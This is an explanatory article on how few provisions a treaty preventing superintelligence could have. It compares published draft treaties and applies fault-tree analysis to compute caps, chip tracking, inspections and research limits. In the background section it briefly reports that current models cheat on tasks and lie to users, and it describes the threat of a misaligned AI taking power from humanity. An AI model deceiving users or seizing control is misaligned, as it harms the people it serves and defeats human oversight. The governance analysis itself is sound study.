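# How Few Provisions Could a Superintelligence Treaty Have? Testing Which Ones Are Necessary

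## Background: what a superintelligence treaty would limit, and what makes a provision necessary

Superintelligence means AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, though several companies say they intend to. A superintelligence treaty would be an agreement between states to prevent or delay its creation. None exists, but several groups have published drafts of widely differing length. Some consist of a single cap on the size of AI training with a few supporting duties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a much longer draft, with fifteen articles. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that favours a halt. Every duty in a treaty takes effort to negotiate and gives some government a reason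 to stay out, so it is useful to know which ones a treaty could do without.

### How developers make frontier AI

Current AI models are long lists of numbers called weights; the largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. Computers set the weights in training, without a programmer choosing them, by repeatedly running the model on enormous quantities of text and other data, measuring its errors, and adjusting the weights to reduce them. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, according to the figures that Scher and colleagues use. One NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, can do at most about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. At half that speed, training such a model would take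 more than a century on one chip and about five days on ten thousand.

Developers can make a model more capable by using more computing power or better methods, such as a new arrangement of the model's parts, cleaner data, or a more efficient training procedure. Improvements in methods, which researchers call algorithmic progress, let a developer reach a given capability with less training compute. Because more chips and better methods can substitute for each other, Scher and colleagues argue that a limit on only one of them would let AI keep improving through the other.

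When training ends, the developer can copy the model's weights and run it. Running a trained model is called inference, and it takes far less hardware than training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI study, estimates that a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. The weights of the top openly available models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. A government therefore has to find an industrial site to stop a dangerous model from being trained, but it may have to find a single rack of equipment to stop people from using one that already exists. The line between training and inference is a little blurred, because current "reasoning" models get better results when they run for longer.

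### Why chips give governments something to control

AI chips are extremely hard to make. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* divides the work into design, fabrication and packaging. Fabrication is the most concentrated step. One company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the world's AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI also reports that the fast memory beside the processor comes from three major suppliers. Inspectors who wanted to count new chips would therefore have few factories to watch.

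Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their capacity from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. Together with xAI, they probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents (units of capacity equal to one H100) at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were operating worldwide. A treaty that covered only these three developers would therefore miss most of the world's AI computing capacity.

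It is less clear how many places inspectors would have to visit. Barnett writes that the vast majority of AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. But Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports Epoch AI figures for July 2026 in which about sixty giant sites, some still under construction, account for only about 27% of deployed capacity. Much of the rest may also be in large buildings, but there must be many more than sixty of them. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the stock is also growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year.

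### The risk that drafters have in mind

Scher and colleagues fear that a developer will build a system that pursues goals nobody intended and is capable enough to take power from humanity permanently, plausibly causing human extinction. They reason that training shapes a model's behaviour without letting anyone set or read its goals, and that current models already cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. Experts disagree widely about the size of this risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in a 2025 book that the MIRI draft takes as its starting point, hold that extinction would follow if anyone built superintelligence with anything like present methods. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has spoken of a 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe. In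 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and objects to treating the figure as a fixed property of the technology.

### Five meanings of "a smaller treaty"

A smaller treaty could have fewer provisions or cover a narrower subject. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a moratorium on making new AI chips, which would consist of one ban and a means of monitoring the factories. A narrower treaty could ban only a few obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons. Amodei considers this the most feasible international agreement, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Such a ban would not restrict general AI progress.

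A treaty can also be smaller by having weaker duties, fewer members or a shorter duration. A cap on training, for example, could be set low enough to stop every leading developer, or so high that nobody will reach it for years. On membership, Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a US–Chinese pause without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. A shorter treaty might last five years, whereas the MIRI draft allows for decades.

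A treaty can be small in one of these respects and large in another. The chip moratorium is short and very strict, while a treaty with forty articles on reporting, dialogue and voluntary standards would be long and weak. Shrinking a treaty in one respect can also force it to grow in another. If negotiators shorten the text by removing the limits on research, the parties have to keep lowering the cap on training as methods improve. They also have to inspect ever smaller groups of chips, which makes the inspections more intrusive.

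Provisions are a better unit for measuring a treaty than articles, because a drafter can put several duties in one article or split one duty across several. A provision is a single duty, ban, power or procedure that negotiators could keep or remove separately.

### Sufficient sets, necessary provisions and the removal test

A sufficient set is a group of provisions that together achieve a stated goal, at a stated level of confidence, for a stated time. In symbols, a set S is sufficient for goal G, confidence c and time T if

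P(G holds until T, given that S is in force) ≥ c.

For example, a set of provisions S might count as sufficient if it gives at least a 95% chance that nobody builds superintelligence within twenty years. A provision is necessary if it appears in every sufficient set, so that no combination of the others can replace it.

Nobody can list every sufficient set of provisions, so analysts mostly use a simpler removal test. They take one provision out of a treaty and ask which route to superintelligence then opens. The test is useful, but it can wrongly classify a provision as necessary or unnecessary.

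Testing a provision against only one treaty design can make it look necessary when it isn't. If a treaty built around a cap on training doesn't also limit research, developers can get around the cap by finding methods that need less computing. But Barnett and colleagues think that stopping chip production early enough might delay dangerous AI by decades without research limits. If so, research limits are essential to the first design but not strictly necessary, because another design could work without them. Their paper grades 35 technical measures against five plans as "required", "maybe required" or "helpful", and "maybe required" includes cases where several measures could do the same job. They call the grades preliminary best estimates.

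The opposite mistake comes from overlapping provisions. Suppose a treaty has both whistleblower protection and challenge inspections, which let a party demand a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and either would expose a hidden data centre. Removing just one opens no route, so an analyst who tested them one at a time would call both dispensable. If a negotiator then dropped both, a hidden data centre could become a route around the treaty. A treaty of fifteen provisions has 15 possible single removals, but 32,768 possible combinations of provisions to keep or drop.

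Removing a provision can also strengthen a treaty. Barnett warns that major powers may find intrusive verification politically unacceptable. If one inspection clause keeps China or the United States out, the treaty might work better without that clause.

### What necessity depends on

Which provisions a treaty needs depends on its goal. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) distinguishes a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium that might last decades, from an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop on demand. An Off Switch requires knowing where the chips are, but it need not ban any training until someone uses it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants a slowdown in which training continues, and believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the danger. As a small first step, Anthropic has promised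 to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses this as hopelessly inadequate and wants developers to stop. Because their goals differ, Amodei and Häggström could agree on every technical fact and still list different provisions as necessary.

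A treaty provision may be necessary for a twenty-year halt but not for a six-month pause, and limits on research are an example. Barnett thinks governments would likely need some of these limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10^25 operations to train today, and that better methods cut the requirement threefold each year, the low end of the estimates Barnett cites. After six months the requirement is about 6 × 10^24, which still takes a large data centre, so a cap on training with inspectors at the big sites could hold without any rule on research. After twenty years the requirement has fallen by a factor of about 3.5 billion, to a few seconds' work for one H100. The trend is unlikely to continue unbroken for that long, but a small part of that fall would be enough to make dangerous training too small for the inspectors to catch. By the same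 arithmetic, the chip moratorium could last for decades without research limits only if progress in methods slowed down once computing power stopped growing.

Which provisions are necessary also depends on how much confidence in compliance a government demands. If inspectors could account for 99% of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, the missing 1% would be 160,000, more than Barnett's upper figure for training a frontier model. For this reason, Scher and colleagues insist on locating chips already sold and reject voluntary registration, under which the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding some. A government that accepted much lower assurance might make do with legal liability and company reports, and Barnett concedes that comprehensive monitoring of training may matter little for these.

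Which provisions are necessary also depends on which countries join. The MIRI draft directs its export controls mainly at states outside the agreement. Those controls would serve little purpose if every country able to buy or make AI chips joined and complied, but the treaty could hardly last without them if only the United States and China joined.

Which provisions are necessary also depends on how advanced AI is when the treaty is signed. The regime that Barnett describes, which follows the MIRI draft, would leave inference on existing models unrestricted, on the assumption that those models are not catastrophically dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor inference as well, and nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that substantially help to develop more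 dangerous successors. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If that is right, some current models may already meet the definition, and monitoring inference, which the drafters of 2025 hoped to avoid, may now be necessary. Delay also weakens the chip moratorium, because at Emberson's rate of growth the computing power already in place more than triples each year.

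### Kinds of evidence

No experiment can settle which provisions are necessary. There is only one world to try a treaty on, and a failed trial might be irreversible. If twenty years passed without superintelligence, it would be hard to tell whether the treaty had prevented it or whether it was harder to build than anyone expected. Failure could also go unnoticed for a while because, as Barnett points out, no clear signal marks the point after which restraint is no longer possible.

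The evidence is therefore indirect, and each kind has its own weakness. Comparing drafts shows which provisions their writers thought they needed, but the writers are not independent. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis all work at MIRI, and Barnett's 2026 regime builds on the 2025 draft. Failure analysis, which is the removal test done on paper, is good at finding gaps in a treaty but poor at estimating how likely anyone is to exploit them. Measurements of AI progress and trials of inspection technology provide empirical data, but only on current models and prototypes. Game theory predicts what states with given aims would do, but changing the assumed aims can reverse the prediction.

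Some past treaties did leave provisions out, but they governed missiles, chemicals or fish, which, unlike AI models, cannot be copied onto a portable drive. Existing rules and company pledges show what governments and developers will accept while doing so is politically easy. Statistical studies can cover hundreds of agreements, but they are prone to selection bias. Governments tend to sign treaties they already expect to obey, so a treaty with strong inspections may have a good compliance record because of which governments joined rather than because of the inspections.

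## The draft treaties compared, from short to long

The nearest thing to a negotiating record for a superintelligence treaty is a handful of drafts by researchers and campaigners, who each had to decide what to leave out. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on AI systems above a fixed amount of training compute. In 2025 the Existential Risk Observatory, a small research group, proposed a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty", which would let developers continue above a compute threshold if they passed audits and let government safety institutes order a pause. Scher and colleagues published their fifteen-article draft in November 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario rather than a legal text. Its recommended path, Plan A, is a US–Chinese deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to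 2040.

| | Miotti | Existential Risk Observatory | Scher and colleagues | AI Futures Project (Plan A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | No human-level AI or superintelligence until states can control it | Keep the risk of losing control of AI acceptable | No superintelligence, for decades if necessary | Delay superintelligence to 2040 and use the time for safety research |
| What it caps | Bans systems above 10^24 FLOP, regulates those above 10^21 | Requires audits above a compute threshold | Bans training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 | Growth in computing power, then capability at the level of top experts |
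| Chip tracking | States report their own large concentrations | Compute determines which developers face audits | All clusters above 16 H100-equivalents in declared sites | 98.5% of chips in audited sites |
| Research rules | None; parties lower the caps as methods improve | Institutes can pause a developer's work | Bans or controls on research into general AI and AI chips | Open research, with progress in methods held back |
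| Verification | Mostly left to later talks | Audits of models, security and governance | Inspectors, cameras, interviews, national intelligence | Monitored data centres, mutual access to research |
| Enforcement, including against non-members | Reports to the UN Security Council | Incentives to join | Export bans and sanctions, with force as a last resort | Data centres that the other side can destroy if the deal fails |
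| Duration | Until an agency finds development safe; six months' notice to leave | Any pause depends on the institutes' judgement of risk | Unlimited; twelve months' notice to leave | Pause from about 2035 to 2040, longer if necessary |

### Short drafts and what they postpone

Miotti's treaty has fourteen articles, only one fewer than the draft by Scher and colleagues, but it is much shorter because several of its articles commit the parties only to further talks. States report the size and location of their own large stocks of advanced chips. They accept that others must be able to check these reports and detect secret sites, but the treaty does not set up an inspectorate. The parties must negotiate in good faith over access for independent evaluators and an international agency that would verify compliance and adjust the caps. The treaty takes effect 60 days after any two countries have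 ratified it.

Some of the wording in Miotti's treaty is also stricter than it looks, because the ban covers possession and use as well as development. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the fifteen-article draft, OpenAI's GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so Miotti's treaty would have forced OpenAI to withdraw a product it was already selling in 2023. Scher and colleagues let people keep using existing models and limit only further training of them.

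Miotti's treaty places no limits on research. It defines "algorithmic improvement" but attaches no duty to the term. Instead, the parties meet at least once a year to review the caps, which Miotti expects them to lower as methods improve. About two years later, Scher and colleagues chose the same figure, 10^24 FLOP, for the training cap in their longer treaty. If methods improved threefold a year in between, a developer could do with 10^24 FLOP in late 2025 what had taken about 9 × 10^24 in 2023, so the longer treaty's cap would be looser in practice.

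Above the compute threshold, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which the Existential Risk Observatory published in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), would require audits of a developer's models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the bodies that Britain, the United States and other countries set up to test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could halt development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty's effect depends almost entirely on what counts as unacceptable, which the proposal leaves for later. The paper points to nuclear power, where the US regulator aims for a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year, but nobody knows how to calculate such a figure for a new AI model. Scher and colleagues say they would also have preferred to cap capability, but settled for compute because nobody can confidently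 predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

An even shorter proposal, *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, asks the American and Chinese presidents to sign a treaty banning the development of unsafe AI. That ban could be written in one sentence, but the two governments would still have to agree on what counts as unsafe, who tests for it, and how to find developers who avoid the tests. A fair count of the provisions in any of these short drafts would have to include the rules that the later talks or the new institutions produce.

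### The fifteen articles by function

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence, for legal purposes, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that, so the draft treats any unauthorised AI development that breaks the draft's training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. A developer who wants to use more than 10^22 FLOP must report the training run in advance, open its code and data to review, and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run. A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which here means further training of a finished model. Scher and colleagues included the post-training limit because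 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of those models are free to download and modify.

The chip rules cover any linked group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. States have 120 days to locate these clusters and bring them into declared sites, and must then update their registers at least every 90 days. Large data centres can stay where they are, and owners keep their chips.

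Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters to fit the caps on training. Sixteen H100s at half speed take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, the banned level. If the limit were 160, an unmonitored cluster could reach that level in about ten weeks, so loosening either the cap on training or the limit on clusters weakens the other. The limit fits the post-training ban less well, because 16 chips could reach its 10^23 threshold in about ten weeks. Chip tracking alone would therefore not enforce that ban, which would depend more on domestic law and informants.

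Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and the parties could limit how many chips factories make each year. At declared sites, inspectors would use cameras, power readings and repeat runs of declared work to check what the chips are doing. If they couldn't verify this, the owner would have to switch the hardware off.

The articles on research cover work that would make general AI more capable or much cheaper to train, spread training across unmonitored sites, or improve AI chips. A technical body decides which of this research to ban and which to monitor. Each country sets up an agency to enforce the rules, and American and Chinese officials interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier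 development.

The United States and China initially make up the Executive Council, which governs the treaty by consensus. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can tighten the limits for thirty days without waiting for the council. Any party can request a challenge inspection, which requires the country concerned to open the site within 24 hours. But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory. A veto would look suspicious and might prompt sanctions. Even so, the inspection clause is weakest against the two countries most able to build superintelligence. To catch each other cheating, they would have to rely largely on their intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom the draft promises asylum.

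Enforcement begins with trade restrictions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. If these fail, or there is no time for them, a member may sabotage a project, seize its chips or attack its facilities, whether or not the project is in a member state. The other members agree not to retaliate. A country that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and must give up or disable its covered chips and chip-making equipment before it goes.

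### The drafters' case for a long treaty

Scher and colleagues ask "Wouldn't a less costly plan work?" and answer objections one by one. They argue against waiting to pause until later because nobody can tell in advance when a model will become dangerous, and governments that waited too long would also have to monitor inference. They concede that a shorter pause of five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they reply that it might not be enough, and that governments can end a long treaty early if the problems turn out to be easier than expected.

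Another objection is that governments needn't hunt for old chips, because new ones will soon outnumber them. Scher and colleagues answer that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. They also argue that without limits on research, better methods would undermine any cap on training. Some people would rather build defences against dangerous AI, but Scher and colleagues reply that some weapons, possibly including biological ones, are much cheaper to use than to defend against.

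Most of these answers are persuasive if the treaty has to hold for decades and a single failure could be fatal, but less so for a government that wants it to last only five or ten years. They also concern only the most expensive parts of the treaty. Scher and colleagues defend the articles on disputes, technical reviews and amendments in separate notes, which rely heavily on precedents from nuclear and chemical treaties. They admit that precedent shows that a mechanism is feasible but not that it would work for AI.

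They also concede in their notes that several provisions could be replaced or dropped. Gathering chips into declared sites might be unnecessary if governments could monitor them remotely, though the authors expect that technology to take another two to five years to develop. A ban on making new AI chips could replace tracking them. Keeping AI chips apart from other computer hardware would help inspectors but isn't strictly necessary. The treaty could even leave out the clause on the use of force, since states would keep their right to self-defence, but the authors think stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent.

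So by the drafters' account, none of these provisions is necessary. They also consider destroying the world's AI chips, which would remove the need to monitor how people use them, but decide that the gain in safety is not clearly worth the loss. They suggest no substitute for locating the existing chips, limiting research and being ready to act against a violator. Even the need for research limits is open to doubt, given the chip moratorium that three of the drafters considered elsewhere.

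### A staged path to adoption

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign all of this at once. They sketch a path in six stages, which they describe as a hypothetical and not a recommendation:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They begin tracking chips and research, and fund work on verification.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and data centres, and warn each other of large training runs.
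3. They negotiate the caps and the other main articles, and test ways of verifying how chips are used.
4. The full treaty takes effect, and other countries join.
5. The world uses the time to work on AI safety and to prepare for the economic and political effects of superintelligence.
6. Developers build superintelligence with the safeguards that this work has produced.

The path makes the treaty look more attainable, but it conflicts with the drafters' case for urgency. They give no dates, and they argue elsewhere that with each delay, more chips spread around the world and monitoring gets harder. The same trade-off arises in their notes on chips, where they consider giving states ten days to declare data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another thirty for those above 10,000. The staggered deadlines would give inspectors time to build capacity, but would also give governments more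 time to hide chips.

MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* distinguishes between easier-to-pass laws that serve mainly as stepping stones and harder ones that address the core of the problem. In the staged path, the pacts of the first two stages are stepping stones. They are small treaties that prepare for the cap on training, and nobody expects them to replace it.

### Plan A and its variants

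The AI Futures Project shares MIRI's fear of losing control of superintelligence, but Plan A has a different goal. The United States and China let AI keep improving under supervision until the mid-2030s, when it matches top human experts in every field. They then pause to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and proceed to superintelligence in 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, report that the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. They also report that the economy grows by about 85% in a year before the pause, with tradable permits for computing power to limit growth to one doubling a year.

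In *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), both governments declare their computing power, and 98.5% of chips sit in audited "whitesites". *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the parties starting with a stopgap deal and strengthening it later, because the verification technology would take one or two years to develop. Each side needs assurance that the other can't race ahead with its existing data centres if the deal collapses. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, explains that the largest sites would therefore be located where an opponent could disable or destroy them.

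Plan A and the MIRI draft differ most over research. Plan A requires developers to open their AI research to each other and to the public. Regulators also try to slow progress in methods, so that most improvement comes from larger training runs, which are easier to see. The MIRI draft bans those larger runs and restricts the research.

The two plans also tolerate very different numbers of hidden chips. At the end of 2025, 1.5% of the world's AI computing capacity would have been about 240,000 H100-equivalents, or 15,000 times the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues leave unmonitored. Plan A can tolerate this only if a secret project would be too slow to matter before 2040. One reader in the AI Futures Project's discussion of the scenario calculated that the scenario's secret project would be expected to reach superintelligence in about 2044. The reader found this implausibly slow, because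 in the scenario an open race would reach superintelligence only about a year after the deal takes hold, and a secret project could use the published research. If a secret project could move much faster than the scenario assumes, accounting for 98.5% of computing capacity would not be enough.

The scenario is detailed, but it also lacks a decision procedure, which the formal drafts mostly supply. A critical essay, also titled *AI 2040*, calls Plan A only half of a deal because it explains how governments would see what is happening in each other's data centres but not how they would decide what to do about it. Scher and colleagues propose a council that acts by consensus, although such a council can deadlock.

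The scenario includes an alternative called Plan S, a much longer halt. One participant in the online discussion said it was meant to gain more than 25 years. One of the scenario's writers told another critic that Plan S might even be better than Plan A. The scenario develops Plan S in less detail, however, and leaves its outcome open. Plan S is closer to the MIRI draft, and the choice between it and Plan A depends partly on how long a treaty can last. Another commenter took the scenario to assume that any slowdown will eventually break down, in which case a longer halt helps only if alignment research makes progress in the meantime.

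"Plan A*" comes from the discussion, not the scenario itself. A staff member of Lightcone, which helped produce the scenario, uses the name for a plan that would severely restrict the supply of computing power but let research on methods continue. This person thinks it would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. If that is right, the treaty could drop the research articles and the agencies and interviews needed to enforce them, the largest reduction in any of these proposals. But the estimate is one person's judgement in an online comment, with no calculation to support it.

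### Smaller pacts as an alternative

Some critics think even Plan A asks for too much. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that deliberately vulnerable data centres could tempt a rival to seize them or destroy them in a false alarm. Friedman sees more promise in modest cooperation between the United States and China. The two countries would notify each other of important activities, allow managed access to declared civilian clusters, run common tests for specific catastrophic capabilities and set up crisis hotlines. Much of this resembles the second stage of the path Scher and colleagues describe. Each government would learn more about the other's AI, but both could still train larger models.

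Wagman's pact, proposed in September 2026, would pair shared warning signs with enforceable brakes. Its text could be brief, but to work, any pact of this kind needs agreed tests for the warning signs, access to the systems to run them, and someone with the power to stop a developer who fails. Those requirements are close to the audits and pausing powers of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

### What agreement among the drafters is worth

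All four main drafts use computing power to decide which AI development to regulate. They all require outside checks on the largest developers or sites, and they all allow for the limits to change as AI does. Three of the four depend on the United States and China, while Miotti's could take effect without either. They differ on whether to restrict research or publish it, whether training may continue above the threshold, how many hidden chips are tolerable, and whether to provide for the use of force.

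The features that the drafts have in common can't be assumed to form a minimal treaty. A provision missing from one draft is unnecessary only if that draft would work without it, and nobody has tried any of them. Miotti leaves out inspectors, for example, which may mean that a treaty can do without them or that Miotti's treaty would fail. Drafters can also include the same provision out of habit. Miotti borrowed from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties, as did Scher and colleagues, and both drafts include regular review conferences.

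The drafters have also read and advised one another. Scher and colleagues thank Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen for comments on their draft, and the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists both among Plan A's six authors. Larsen previously did research at MIRI, according to his biography in *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier proposals by Miotti, and both drew on the same 2023 treaty blueprint. The four drafts are therefore not fully independent of one another. All four also assume that frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips, so a method that removed this need would undermine them all.

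The disagreements are better evidence, because a shared background can't explain them. Kokotajlo and Larsen commented on the MIRI draft and fear much the same outcome as MIRI, but they still helped write a plan that lets training grow and publishes the research MIRI would ban. Part of the difference comes from their goals, since a treaty that has to last until 2040 can allow more than a treaty that has to last for decades. The rest depends on factual questions that reading more drafts can't settle, such as how fast methods would improve without more chips and how much a secret project could achieve.

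## Failure analysis: which provision blocks which route to superintelligence

Much of the disagreement between the drafters is about how a treaty would fail. Failure analysis tackles that question in five steps:

1. State the goal, including how long the treaty must hold and with what confidence.
2. List the routes by which it could fail.
3. Mark which provisions block each route.
4. Find the smallest sets of provisions that block every route.
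5. Remove provisions from the full treaty, singly and in groups, and see which routes open.

Engineers worked out the logic for American missiles and spacecraft in the 1960s, and the nuclear industry adopted it after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

The usual tool is a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA's guide to the method, tells analysts to take small steps and look only for the immediate causes at each one. Logic gates join the causes. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough. A valve is shut if it is broken or if someone closed it by mistake. At an AND gate, every cause must be present. A spacecraft with two fuel cells and a battery loses all power only if all three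 fail.

A cut set is a combination of basic failures that brings about the top event, and it is minimal if every failure in it is needed. The spacecraft's power supply has one minimal cut set, which contains three failures. A cut set with only one failure is a weak link, and engineers usually fix those first. The same tree also yields success sets, which are groups of failures chosen so that if engineers prevent all of them, the top event cannot happen.

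In a fault tree for a treaty, the basic failures are missing provisions. A minimal cut set is a group of provisions whose combined absence opens a route to superintelligence, where the absence of only some of them would not. A minimal success set is a group of provisions that is sufficient to block every route but would not be if any provision were removed. A provision is necessary if it forms a cut set by itself, because every sufficient set must contain it. This holds only if the tree includes all the substitutes that negotiators could use.

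*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) contains an early fault tree for this field. In its model, a catastrophe requires six conditions at once, including that someone builds an AI that can improve itself, that attempts to contain it fail, and that attempts to give it safe goals fail. Preventing any one of the six would prevent the catastrophe. A treaty against superintelligence works on only one of them, the building of the AI. Since there are several ways to build it, the treaty has to block them all.

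Barrett and Baum left probabilities out of their tree because they considered many of them highly uncertain. Ten years later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that analyses of catastrophic AI risk are still difficult to use to prioritize safeguards.

### Six routes and seven provisions

The following example is an illustration, with provisions simplified from the draft by Scher and colleagues. The goal is that nobody builds superintelligence for twenty years. The full treaty has seven provisions:

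- a cap on training
- monitoring of chip use at declared sites
- a register of existing chips
- tracking of new chips from the factory
- challenge inspections of suspected sites
- limits on research, including research done by AI
- pressure on non-members, such as export controls and sanctions

| Route to superintelligence | Provisions that block it | The route opens if |
|---|---|---|
| Open large training run at a declared site | Cap on training; monitoring of chip use | either is missing |
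| Hidden run on existing chips | Chip register; challenge inspections | both are missing |
| Hidden run on new or smuggled chips | Tracking of new chips; challenge inspections | both are missing |
| Training in a non-member state | Pressure on non-members | it is missing |
| Small runs made sufficient by better methods | Limits on research | they are missing |
| Existing model used to do AI research | Limits on research; monitoring of chip use | either is missing |

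Monitoring is the only way to check whether developers respect the cap, and the cap gives inspectors a limit to enforce, so neither provision works without the other. The register and the inspections can substitute for each other, because the register would show that chips had gone missing and an inspection could find the chips without the register.

The tree has six minimal cut sets, which are the smallest sets of provisions whose absence opens a route to superintelligence. Four contain a single provision: the cap, the monitoring, the limits on research or the pressure on non-members. The other two pair the inspections with either the register or the tracking of new chips. Of the 128 possible combinations of the seven provisions, only five block every route.

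Two of those five are minimal success sets. Both include the four provisions that form cut sets by themselves. The smaller set adds the inspections, for a total of five provisions, and the larger adds the register and the tracking, for a total of six. In this example, four provisions are therefore necessary. None of the other three is necessary individually, but a treaty that omitted all three would fail.

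The removal test gives the same result. Removing any of the four necessary provisions opens at least one route, whereas removing the register, the tracking or the inspections alone opens none. A negotiator could drop both the register and the tracking without opening a route, but dropping the inspections too would open two.

The five-provision treaty is implausible because inspectors with no record of who owns which chips would have little idea where to look. The tree doesn't show this problem because each provision in it is either working or absent.

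The result also depends on which provisions the analyst considers. Barnett mentions that, as a last resort, states could switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. If the analyst added this as an eighth provision, neither the cap nor the monitoring would be necessary, since chips that are switched off can't train anything. However, people would lose the AI services they already use.

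### Adding probabilities

Cut sets show which gaps would be fatal but not how likely anyone is to use them. Suppose that, with all seven provisions in force, each of the six routes still has a 5% chance of succeeding in any year, and that the routes are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 26%.

If negotiators dropped a provision and this raised the risk on one route from 5% to 50%, the total would become

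1 − 0.95^5 × 0.5 ≈ 61%.

Closing one route completely, by contrast, would only lower the total from 26% to 23%. Strengthening a provision that already works fairly well therefore reduces the risk much less than removing it would increase it. Stamatelatos and colleagues give engineers one measure of how far the total risk would fall if a given failure never happened, and another of how far it would rise if that failure were certain. The removal test is closer to the second measure. An analyst who looked only at possible improvements could easily dismiss a provision the treaty needs.

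A 5% yearly risk on each route is also far too high for a long treaty. After ten years, the chance that at least one route had succeeded would be about 95%. To have a 95% chance of holding for twenty years, a treaty would have to keep the risk on each of six equally risky routes below about 0.04% a year, or roughly 1 in 2,300. It would be very hard to show that any provision achieves this.

The assumption that the routes are independent matters less. The total would be 30% if no two routes could succeed in the same year, and 5% if all six always succeeded or failed together. Assuming independence gives a figure near the top of that range.

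### Removing provisions in groups

Testing a treaty by removing one provision at a time is most misleading when provisions overlap. Suppose that two kinds of inspection each independently catch 80% of hidden data centres. A hidden data centre then escapes both 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). It escapes 20% of the time if one kind of inspection is removed, and always if both are.

If someone attempts a hidden run in one year out of four, and inspectors stop every attempt they catch, the yearly risk from this route is 1% with both inspections, 5% with one and 25% with neither. Removing only one inspection adds four percentage points, which a government might accept in return for another country's signature. Removing both adds 24 points, three times the sum of the increases from removing each one alone.

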